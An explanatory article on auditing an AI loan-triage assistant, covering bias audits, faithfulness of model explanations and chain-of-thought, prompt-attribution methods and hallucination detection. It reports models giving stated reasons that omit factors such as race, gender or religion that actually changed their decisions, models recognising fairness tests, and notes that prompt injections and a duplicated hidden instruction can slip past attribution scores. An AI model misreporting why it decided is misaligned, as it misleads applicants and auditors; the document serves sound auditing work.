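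Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to check whether their analysis could detect them. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. The audit is therefore better at ruling out large disparities than small ones.

They also found problems that any auditor could run into. When the models ranked four copies of one application under different names, they always declared a tie. They also declared ties when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties were not evidence about the effect of race. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. In one set of reworded prompts, Black names scored 0.32 points lower, but the two groups of names had been attached to different applications. After the researchers corrected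 this, the difference was 0.01 points.

Earlier audits have found bias in different directions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews them, citing one in which Black women received the worst advice and another in which hiring recommendations favoured White women. Some of the difference comes from the models, which have changed a good deal since 2023, and some probably comes from the prompts. A name can only change a decision that is already close, and the details that Karvonen and Marks added lowered Mistral Small's acceptance rate from 87% to 40%, so more candidates may have been close to the cutoff. Vohra and Ravikiran used short, plain prompts and switched reasoning off where they could. Their result is encouraging for the newer models, but it doesn't show how those models behave with a lender's full instructions.

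A lender should also test the steps that lead up to a decision. *MortarBench* (2026), a set of tests for models that process mortgage files, asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin. The models flagged 15.7% of deposits from people with English names and 74.0% of those from people with non-English names. The question encourages guessing, and the researchers varied the name as a clue, so this gap is not the same as a gap in loan refusals. But applicants whose deposits are marked as foreign may face extra questions, which an audit of approvals alone could miss.

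### Reasons that leave out what mattered

The assistant's explanation is a claim about what caused its decision, so the tester can check it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a simple rule, in which the tester changes one factor and compares whether the decision changed with whether the explanation mentions that factor. An explanation fails if it cites a factor that made no difference, as the assistant's did with the ratio, or omits one that did.

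Omissions from models' stated reasons are well documented. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, repeating the question 100 times, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender. They based the example on 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, who were among the first to show that models' explanations can leave out the influence of biased prompts.

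Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the reasons their models gave in the settings with significant gaps. They looked most closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the candidate's demographic details did. For one résumé, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because her skills were transferable from government work, and rejected "Todd Baker" partly because he lacked experience at a modern technology company. Some of the 63 changes may have happened by chance, in which case there was nothing to disclose, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 10 to 11 points in that setting.

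Arcuschin and colleagues found the same pattern in loan decisions, without choosing in advance which factors to test. One language model read a few sample applications and proposed factors that might matter. Others wrote versions of each application with and without each factor, and checked whether the tested model cited that factor as a reason. The researchers reported a factor if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

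In one example, a single sentence about religion turned a rejection by Claude Sonnet 4 into an approval. The finances were identical, but the rejection described the debt-to-income ratio as a serious problem, while the approval described it as outweighed by good credit. Across 2,500 applications, the model's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants from minority religions, and its explanations cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. Two Gemma models favoured applications written in a formal tone, a preference few auditors would have thought to test for.

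The method found 85% of the biases that the researchers planted for the model to keep secret. But it can only find factors that the first model proposes, and some of the factors it finds may be legitimate.

### Do reasoning models disclose more?

The reasoning many models write before they answer, called a chain of thought, may be closer to the real process. Researchers often test this with planted hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is C", and keep the cases in which the model switches to C. Then they check whether the chain of thought mentions using the hint.

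Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so detail is not a sign that an explanation is faithful.

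Young repeated the test on 12 open models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on model family and training than on model size. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Staff at companies that use closed models may see only the final answer, and so miss many of these acknowledgements.

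These percentages are imprecise. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects more generally to judging faithfulness from single runs, since explanations and answers both vary between runs. If a model switches to the hinted answer by chance, the hint did not influence the answer, so omitting the hint does not make the explanation unfaithful.

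Another problem, according to Mayne and colleagues, is that newer models fall for planted hints less often. This leaves few cases for a test that relies on tricking the model, but it does not mean that the explanations have become faithful. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that reasoning models were more faithful than other models on ordinary questions, but still not entirely faithful.

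### Putting a number on faithfulness

Matton and colleagues turned the comparison into a score. For each fact in a question, they measured how far the model's answers shifted when the fact changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

$$D = \sum_y P_{\text{changed}}(y)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{changed}}(y)}{P_{\text{original}}(y)}$$

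They also measured how often the explanations cited the fact as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two measures across all the facts in the question, so it is 1 if the explanations cite facts in proportion to their effects.

For the loan file, the divergence is 0.63 for the gap, 0.005 for the ratio and 0.003 for the name. In the 100 baseline runs, the assistant cited the gap 50 times, the ratio 32 times and the name never. Matton and colleagues would also count the explanations for the changed files. The correlation is high, at about 0.78, even though nearly a third of the runs gave a reason that the test does not support. With only three facts, the correlation depends mostly on the gap. Matton and colleagues pooled information across questions because each question had few facts.

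The study tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 medical exam questions, collecting 50 answers to each version of a question. On the social bias questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, above the more advanced GPT-4o (0.56) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.62), although the uncertainty intervals overlap widely. On the medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 0.30. In one medical case, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. The explanations always mentioned her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect.

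A higher score did not mean that the omissions were less harmful. GPT-4o's explanations more often left out that it had declined to choose because a question mentioned someone's social identity, while GPT-3.5's more often left out a social bias. A lender should therefore check which facts the explanations get wrong as well as the score.

### The case for self-explanations

So far the evidence is mostly about failures, and much of it comes from tests designed to find them. Mayne and colleagues asked whether explanations are useful on ordinary cases. If an explanation is faithful, someone who reads it should be better at predicting what the model will do with a slightly different case. They gave a second model a question, the first model's answer and a similar question from the same dataset, and had it predict the first model's next answer with and without the explanation. Their measure is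 the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has delivered 30% of the possible gain.

The gain was between 11% and 37% across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Each pair consisted of similar cases from real data that could differ in two facts at once, which avoids the implausible edits that weaken other tests. The gain is good evidence that explanations contain information about how a model decides.

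This is weaker evidence that the explanations report the model's own process. Mayne and colleagues also swapped in explanations written by unrelated models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's, so a model with no access to the process it was explaining provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining advantage is small, but it appeared in every family and may reflect some self-knowledge.

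Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that both people and language models predicted a model's answers to altered yes-or-no questions better after reading its explanations. The size of the gain depended on how the researchers altered the questions. For the models making predictions, explanations written after the answer helped slightly more than step-by-step reasoning, so an explanation doesn't have to record the reasoning to be useful.

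Despite the average gain, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five models that made predictions in the study by Mayne and colleagues. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

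The lender can reasonably treat the assistant's reasons as good suggestions for what to test. A tester who had never seen the file could have read the 50 runs that cited the gap and quickly found the fact that mattered most. But she would also have found the ratio, and only the run with the changed file showed which of the two mattered more. Asking the assistant what would have changed its answer doesn't replace this test. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a study of explanations for refused requests, cites several earlier findings that the changes models propose often don't alter their decisions, though larger models do better. If the assistant says that a lower ratio would have led to approval, the tester still has to lower the ratio and run the file again.

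## Dividing an answer's cause among the passages of a prompt

The tester changed the employment gap because she already suspected that it affected the answer. But the file contains six documents and perhaps 100 sentences, and she might never have thought to test the sentence that mattered most. Attribution methods score every part of the input. Most delete parts in various combinations, record how the answer changes and turn the changes into scores. The choice of method matters because two standard methods can give the same passage scores of 0.02 and 0.31.

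The formulas below use $v(S)$ for the probability of REFER when the file contains only the parts in the set $S$. Measuring $v(S)$ takes one call if the API returns token probabilities and the assistant doesn't reason before answering; otherwise it takes many runs.

### Deleting one passage at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out. The tester deletes each part in turn, puts it back, and records how far the probability falls. With $N$ for the complete file, the score of part $i$ is

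$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

A file with $n$ parts takes $n+1$ calls, which is 7 for the six documents or 101 for 100 sentences.

The method runs into trouble when two passages state the same fact. The employment record and the applicant's letter both mention the 14-month gap. Suppose the tester keeps the other four documents in place and tries every combination of these two:

| Employment record | Letter | Probability of REFER |
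|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Deleted | 0.20 |
| Kept | Deleted | 0.80 |
| Deleted | Kept | 0.80 |
| Kept | Kept | 0.82 |

The first figure is lower than the 31 referrals in 100 she found after rewriting the applicant's history, because deletion also removes everything else in the two documents.

Leave-one-out gives each document a score of 0.82 − 0.80 = 0.02. Each score is small because the other document still mentions the gap, but deleting both documents lowers the probability by 0.62. If the tester had to count answers, she would need about 6,000 runs of each version to distinguish a difference of 0.02 from chance.

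*AttriBoT* (2024) tests ways to reduce the computation leave-one-out needs on long prompts. One runs a smaller model in place of the one that gave the answer, but the smaller the substitute, the less closely its scores matched the original model's.

### Sharing the effect among passages

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The tester imagines starting without the documents and adding them one at a time in random order. A document's Shapley value is the average change in probability when it arrives:

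$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before part $i$. The two documents have only two possible orders. If the employment record comes first, it raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.80, a change of 0.60. If it comes after the letter, it raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.82, a change of 0.02. Its score is the average of these changes, 0.31. The letter also scores 0.31, and the two scores add up to the full effect of 0.62.

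Both 0.02 and 0.31 are correct. The leave-one-out figure, 0.02, measures what would have changed if the letter had been missing and everything else had stayed the same. An applicant who wonders whether she should have left out the letter needs this figure, which shows that leaving it out would hardly have helped. The Shapley value, 0.31, is the letter's fair share of the total effect. It is useful to someone who wants to know how much of the referral came from each document, but it doesn't predict the result of any particular deletion.

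Shapley values can hide a difference that leave-one-out reveals. Suppose a policy excerpt tells the assistant to refer applicants with long gaps, and the assistant is likely to do so only if it has both the excerpt and the employment record. The probability of REFER is 0.82 with both and 0.20 otherwise. Each document again has a Shapley value of 0.31, but now deleting either one lowers the probability by 0.62. A passage can therefore have a Shapley value of 0.31 whether or not deleting it alone would change the answer.

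Repeating a fact also makes each passage that mentions it look less important. If a third document mentioned the gap and any one of the three were enough, each would get about 0.21, even though the gap would matter as much as before.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score called RISE that is meant to give no credit for repetition. It measures only the information that a passage adds about the output once the rest of the prompt is known. In their example, someone asks three people the way to a café, and the second repeats the first one's directions. They think the first person should get the credit and the second almost none. However, their own mathematics gives exact duplicates a score of zero each, so the explanation would leave out the directions that the traveller followed. They hope the score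 will help to expose malicious instructions in a prompt, but an attacker could hide an instruction from RISE by pasting it in twice.

Computing exact Shapley values for $n$ parts requires every combination of those parts, which takes $2^n$ versions of the file. Six documents need 64 versions, and 20 passages need over a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore computes exact values only for small sets of documents. For larger sets, it estimates them from a sample of ten combinations per document.

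### Fitting a line to random deletions

A tester can also delete parts at random and fit a simple formula to the results. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, was designed for classifiers and works in this way. Each altered file $j$ becomes a row $z_j$ of ones and zeros, with a one for every part that remains. LIME then chooses a constant $b$ and a weight $w_i$ for each part to minimise

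$$\sum_j \pi(z_j)\,\bigl(v(z_j) - b - w \cdot z_j\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The weights $w_i$ are the attribution scores. The function $\pi$ gives more influence to files that are close to the original. The last term, a LASSO penalty, pushes small weights to zero so only a few parts keep a score.

The choice of $\pi$ can determine the result. Without the penalty, LIME gives each of the two documents that mention the gap a score of 0.31 if all four versions have equal weight. The score falls towards 0.02 if the version without either document has almost no weight. If the full file has a weight of 1, each single deletion 0.5 and the double deletion 0.1, the score is 0.14. LIME's designers chose this function by rule of thumb, so a LIME score means little unless the tester also reports the setting used for $\pi$.

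One choice of $\pi$ yields Shapley values, and a method called Kernel SHAP uses it:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

Here $|z|$ is the number of parts that remain. With six documents, a version that keeps one or five of them counts six times as much as a version that keeps three.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted the approach to generated text. Their method has four steps:

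1. Make 32 altered prompts, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
2. For each altered prompt, compute the probability $p$ that the model would give the original answer, word for word.
3. Convert each probability to a logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a straight line can predict values below 0 or above 1, which probabilities cannot take.
4. Fit a linear formula with a LASSO penalty, counting all the altered prompts equally, and use its weights as scores.

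The method can use fewer model calls than the text has sentences because an answer usually depends on only a few of them. In one example, 32 altered prompts were enough for a text of 98 sentences. In theory, the number of altered prompts required grows in proportion to $k \log d$, where $d$ is the number of sentences and $k$ is the number that matter. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) relies on the same property to score individual tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that scoring single words may take more calls, because an answer can depend on many words and words depend on each other more than sentences do.

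*AttriBoT* describes ContextCite as an approximation of leave-one-out, but the two can differ widely when passages overlap. For the employment record and the letter, the ContextCite formula without its penalty gives each document a large effect of 1.45 logits. The fitted line predicts a REFER probability of 0.33 with neither document, 0.67 with only one and 0.90 with both, while the true values are 0.20, 0.80 and 0.82. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected the line to fit badly when several passages contain the same information. They advise users to set aside a few altered prompts and check whether the scores predict the results.

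Scoring the original answer also causes a problem when part of the answer follows from something the model has already written. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer that states that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The source text contains his birth year, but the method may trace his age to no source, because the model can work it out from its previous sentence. The same would happen with an assistant that reasons before it answers. If the tester deletes documents but keeps the original reasoning, the label will seem to depend on none of them, since the reasoning already contains the conclusion. She has to let the assistant reason again for each version of the prompt, which brings back the run-to-run variation.

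### Finding passages that act together

A single score for each passage can't show that two passages overlap or that each needs the other. The tester can measure this for a pair by subtracting their separate effects from their joint effect:

$$I_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

For the two documents that mention the gap, this interaction is 0.82 − 0.80 − 0.80 + 0.20 = −0.58. A negative value means the passages overlap. For the employment record and the policy excerpt, it is +0.62, which means they affect the answer only together. The Shapley values were the same in both cases.

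Measuring the interaction between one pair of sentences takes four versions of the file, but 100 sentences form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for interactions among up to about 1,000 input parts. It rewrites $v$ as a sum of terms, one for each possible group of parts, and assumes that nearly all of them are close to zero. It chooses which parts to delete using patterns from error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover a message from a noisy signal. Each large term then has a recognisable effect on the outputs, so the method can identify the corresponding group without testing every group.

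Scoring words separately can miss the effects they have in combination. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that do this attribute the review's positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" individually, while SPEX finds that the two words matter as a pair. In another example, GPT-4o mini was given a version of the trolley problem, a well-known ethical puzzle, changed so that the trolley was moving away from the people on the track. It answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error to the word "trolley". SPEX found an interaction among both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

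SPEX needs about 20,000 calls for 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this to about a tenth. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues observed that when a large group of parts matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too, which held for more than 80% of the groups they checked. Their method deletes parts at random, fits a set of small decision trees to the results and reads the important groups from the trees, of which about 200 were enough. Both methods depend on only a few groups being important, and Kang and colleagues note that interpreting the groups by hand can be slow.

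### Working with an API that returns only text

If the lender cannot get probabilities, the tester can still fit a line to random deletions using only the two labels. She runs each altered file once and records 1 for REFER and 0 for APPROVE. The fit averages out the noise, and every run helps to estimate every document's score. With 1,000 runs, the standard error of each score is at most about 0.03.

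Free-text answers are harder to attribute because the tester has to measure how much of the original answer remains in each new one. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) adapted LIME in this way and allowed it up to 1,000 calls per prompt. The prompts averaged about 15 sentences, so LIME nearly always used all 1,000 calls.

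They also developed a method that makes no calls to the model when it explains an answer. First they collect prompts and the model's responses, using about 20,000 calls. They then train a small network to give each pair of prompt and response a number called an energy, which is low if the two belong together. As counterexamples, they use mismatched pairs and responses written by people or other models. A second network learns to select prompt sentences so that those it selects have low energy with a chosen sentence of the response and those it leaves out have high energy. After training, this second network can score a new prompt immediately. LIME, at 1,000 calls per prompt, would use about 20,000 calls to explain 20 prompts, and a method that needs only 32 calls per prompt would use that many to explain 625.

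However, this method never deletes anything from the prompt it is explaining. It has learned which sentences tend to go with which responses, and a sentence can match a response without having influenced it. Rezaee and colleagues describe their results as observational. This is a serious weakness for the lender. When the assistant writes that it referred the file because of the debt-to-income ratio, the network may well select the sentences about income and debt. The score could then seem to confirm the stated reason, although the test with a lower ratio found little effect.

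### Attention weights and gradients

An analyst with white-box access can obtain scores without deleting anything. Attention weights show how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it writes. A gradient shows how fast the log-probability of the answer changes with small changes to the numbers that represent a token. Either method takes about as much computing as one or two ordinary runs.

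Attention weights are less dependable than deletions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues averaged the weights over the whole model and found that the averages identified important sentences almost as well as ContextCite in Llama-3-8B, but much worse in Phi-3-mini. An analyst can't tell in advance how well the weights will work in another model, so she needs to check them with some deletions. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) also reviews earlier research which found that very different attention weights can produce similar predictions.

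### Testing whether the scores are faithful

Researchers test attribution scores by using them to predict what the model will do. One test deletes the passages with the highest scores and measures how far the log-probability of the original answer falls. Another deletes random sets of passages that the method has not seen and compares the results with the predictions. If $\hat{v}$ is the prediction and $\bar{v}$ the average of the true values, a common measure is

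$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \bigl(\hat{v}(S) - v(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S \bigl(v(S) - \bar{v}\bigr)^2}$$

$R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. For the two documents that mention the gap, the best linear fit to the four probabilities has an $R^2$ of 0.70, and adding the interaction raises it to 1.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used both kinds of test on question answering and news summaries, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 calls, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out, attention, gradients and a measure of similarity in meaning. It also found more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP, especially with few calls. Butler and colleagues found that accounting for interactions improved predictions by 15% to 25% over a LASSO fit like ContextCite's. They also cite results in which Shapley values had an $R^2$ below zero.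 This is a good reason not to use Shapley values for prediction, though it doesn't make them wrong, since they are meant to divide an effect fairly. Most of these tests used models with at most 8 billion weights, although Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried ContextCite on a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion.

Planting a cause in the prompt allows a more direct test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document. In 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first 90 times. In two sets of about 20 attacks on Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90% and 85% of cases. In one apparent miss, the attack was supposed to stop the model from summarising an article about a place in New York State, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused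 to summarise the article even without the attack, so that sentence was probably the real cause of the refusal.

Rezaee and colleagues compared methods on biographies that Llama-3.1-8B wrote from lists of facts. They had the model write again using only the facts a method selected, then again using only the others, and measured how far each new text supported the original sentence. The table gives the difference between the two results, so a higher number is better.

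| How the facts were selected | Access | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| LIME with token probabilities | Grey-box | 0.149 |
| LIME with text only | Black-box | 0.131 |
| Leave-one-out | Grey-box | 0.123 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked which facts mattered | Black-box | 0.120 |
| Energy-based method | Black-box | 0.108 |
| Llama, asked about its own answer | Black-box | 0.066 |
| Matching words | Black-box | 0.060 |
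| Random choice | None | −0.244 |

The differences are small partly because a model can write a plausible biography without the right facts. The methods also select different numbers of facts, which affects both halves of the measure. The energy-based method scores close to LIME on this measure, but on one based on token probabilities it scored 0.124, against 0.421 for text-only LIME and 0.725 for simple word matching. Rezaee and colleagues report that their energy-based method outperforms models' explanations of their own answers. This was true for Llama but not for Gemma-2, which scored 0.289 when it selected the facts behind its own biographies, against 0.228 for the energy-based method.

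### Unnatural inputs, disagreement and impossibility

Deleting text can create prompts unlike anything in the model's training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal argued in 2021 that scores based on such inputs partly reflect the model's response to unfamiliar text. If the tester deletes the employment record from the lender's file, for example, the assistant may refer the application because the file is now incomplete, which would make the record look less important than it was. Deletions can also change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that if a text mentions John, then Charlie, then "he", deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

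The tester can reduce the problem by choosing parts that make sense on their own, such as whole documents, or by replacing a document with a neutral one of the same kind. Leave-one-out also keeps closer to the real file than Shapley values or ContextCite, which rely on versions with much of the text missing. Shilpika and colleagues avoid deletion by averaging over everything that could have stood in a token's place. With $r$ for the response and $p$ for the prompt, the score of the token at position $\mu$ is

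$$A_\mu = \ln \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{t} P(r \mid p \text{ with } t \text{ at } \mu)\;P(t \mid \text{rest of } p)}$$

The sum covers every token $t$ in the vocabulary and gives more weight to those that fit the surrounding text. This answers the objection for single tokens, but it requires detailed token probabilities. It also can't be applied to a whole letter, because no one could list every possible replacement.

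Another objection is that the methods often give conflicting results. Krishna and colleagues reported this in 2022 for popular attribution methods, and found that users have no principled way to choose between them. Rezaee and colleagues tested language models by checking how often the sentence that one method ranked highest was in another method's top two. LIME's top sentence was in leave-one-out's top two 76% of the time. For attention rollout, which traces attention through all the layers, the rate was only 12%.

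Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things, as the scores of 0.02 and 0.31 did. Some of it comes from using too few calls, and the rest means that at least one method is wrong about the model. Using the scores to predict the effect of new deletions helps to tell these cases apart. If two sets of scores predict different results from deleting the letter and the credit report together, the tester can delete both and compare the result with each prediction.

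Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that LIME and SHAP can also be deceived by a model built to behave differently on altered inputs.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in 2024 for methods whose scores add up to the total effect and combine linearly, as Shapley values do. For sufficiently flexible models, such scores can be no better than random guessing at showing how the output would respond to a change in the input. The two pairs of documents illustrate the difficulty. All four documents had a Shapley value of 0.31, but deleting one document lowered the probability by 0.02 in one pair and by 0.62 in the other. The result limits what anyone can infer from the scores alone, but the tester can still run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on a specific question and testing it directly.

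### Choosing a method

The right method depends on the question and on how many parts the prompt has. The table gives the number of altered prompts. Each altered prompt takes one call if the API returns probabilities.

| Question | Method | Six documents | 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the answer change without this passage? | Leave-one-out | 7 | 101 |
| What share of the effect belongs to each passage? | Shapley values | 64 | About 1,000 (estimated) |
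| Which few passages matter most? | ContextCite | 32 | 32 to 256 |
| Which passages overlap or need each other? | All combinations, or ProxySPEX | 64 | About 2,000 |
| Which of thousands of similar answers deserve a closer look? | Energy-based method | 20,000 once, then none | 20,000 once, then none |

With six documents, the tester can run all 64 combinations and calculate leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and interactions from the same results, so she doesn't have to choose among them. This costs less than a dollar at the price used earlier if she uses token probabilities. If she has to run each combination 100 times and count the answers, it costs up to $70, or about $390 if the assistant writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning each time.

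If her budget is smaller, she should first look for documents that state the same fact and treat them as one part. Deleting the employment record and the letter together gives a leave-one-out score of 0.62, which would have revealed the effect that deleting each one separately did not. This takes six versions of the file instead of seven and costs about $7 at 100 runs each.

For 100 sentences, ContextCite is a sensible start if the API can return the probability of a given answer. The tester can fit it to 64 altered prompts and set aside another 20 to check its predictions. If the predictions are poor, she can use ProxySPEX to look for interactions between sentences. If the API returns only text, she is better off scoring the six documents first, then dividing only the important ones into sentences.

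She should then delete the passages with the highest scores, separately and together, and compare the change with the noise floor. A high score for the letter doesn't show which of its facts mattered. To find out, she has to change them one at a time, as she did with the gap.

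## Detecting hallucinations from answers and source documents

The lender also has the assistant write a short summary of each file for the loan officer. For this applicant it wrote: "The applicant was out of work for 14 months after a factory closed. Her debt-to-income ratio is 46%, above the limit of 43%." Sensitivity tests could show which documents the summary depended on, but the officer first needs to know whether each statement is true and whether the documents support it.

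### Truth and support

The two answers can differ. A factory may have closed even though no document mentions one. The documents could also support the 46% ratio when it is false, for example if the credit report still lists a loan that the applicant has repaid.

A detector that compares the summary with the documents would flag the factory but not the ratio. The lender would need outside evidence, such as a statement from the other bank, to find the error in the ratio. Detectors meant to check whether claims are true usually have no such evidence, so they rely on signs of uncertainty in the model's output, such as low token probabilities or conflicting answers when the same question is repeated.

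Researchers don't agree on names for these errors. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. In the older usage they describe, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one adds something the source can't confirm. *LLM Hallucination Detection and Interpretability*, a guide for engineers from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, instead uses "extrinsic" for errors about supplied information and "intrinsic" for errors that arise within the model.

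"Confabulation" also has two meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so that a different random seed may give a different answer. Kim and colleagues use it for answers that stay wrong however the question is worded. A company buying a "confabulation" detector should ask which kind it detects.

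### Token probabilities

If the API returns token probabilities, the tester can score a sentence without running the model again. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, tested the average and the maximum of the negative log-probabilities. For a sentence of $J$ tokens with probabilities $p_j$, these are

$$\text{Avg} = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \ln p_j \qquad \text{Max} = \max_j\,(-\ln p_j)$$

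Suppose the four words "after a factory closed" are one token each, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.85. Their negative log probabilities (using the natural log) have an average of 0.38 and a maximum of 1.20, for "factory". The maximum therefore shows where the model was least certain, while the average makes this harder to see because it includes the three more likely words. But "factory" may have a low probability only because "plant" would have fit equally well.

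Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, and checked all 1,908 sentences by hand. They found that 73% were at least partly inaccurate. They then tested whether GPT-3's token probabilities could identify those sentences, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing scores 73 out of 100 on this measure, the same as the share of inaccurate sentences. Ranking sentences by the average negative log-probability of their tokens scored 83, and ranking them by the maximum scored 88.

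A company whose provider doesn't return probabilities could use another model's instead. In a test with the open model LLaMA, the average probability scored 75, barely above guessing. A measure of how evenly LLaMA spread its probability over possible next words scored 81.

### Agreement among repeated answers

The method that gives *SelfCheckGPT* its name needs only text. It assumes that a model which has learned a fact will repeat it, while invented details will vary from one answer to the next:

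1. Take the answer to be checked.
2. Send the same prompt another 20 times at temperature 1.
3. Compare each sentence of the answer with each of the 20 samples. Score 0 if the sample supports the sentence and 1 if it doesn't.
4. Average the 20 scores.

If 12 of 20 new summaries say that a factory closed, a sentence making that claim scores 8/20, or 0.40. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways to compare a sentence with the samples. Asking a language model whether each sample supported the sentence worked best, with a score of 93. An entailment model, a smaller program trained to judge whether one text follows from another, scored 92.5 and used much less computing. Even looking for the word that appeared least often in the samples scored 86.

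Another, harder task was to find the seriously inaccurate sentences in passages that GPT-3 had not made up entirely. The best version scored 53, against 30 for guessing. This task is closer to the lender's problem, since most of a typical summary is right.

The method can also miss mistakes when the model works from documents. All 20 samples use the same file and instructions, so a mistake caused by either will tend to recur, and the agreement between samples will make it look correct.

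### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures disagreement among a model's answers as one number for each question. To calculate it, Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers, group those that mean the same thing, and measure how widely the answers are spread across the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are grouped together if the question asks for the capital of France.

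With $C_i$ for the groups and $P(C_i \mid x)$ for the probability that an answer to prompt $x$ falls into group $i$, the semantic entropy is

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\,\ln P(C_i \mid x)$$

If the API returns token probabilities, the tester adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals so they sum to 1. Otherwise she uses the share of answers in each group, which worked about as well in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues.

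Suppose the tester asks ten times why the applicant's last job ended. Six answers say that a factory closed, three that she left to care for a parent, and one that her contract expired:

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats. Ten identical answers give 0, so if all ten falsely said that a factory had closed, the detector would give the claim the lowest possible risk score.

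Ten samples can also agree by chance, just as ten runs of the same loan file can. For the decision itself, the method provides no information beyond the noise floor, because the entropy of 0.47 nats is calculated from the same 82/18 split between REFER and APPROVE.

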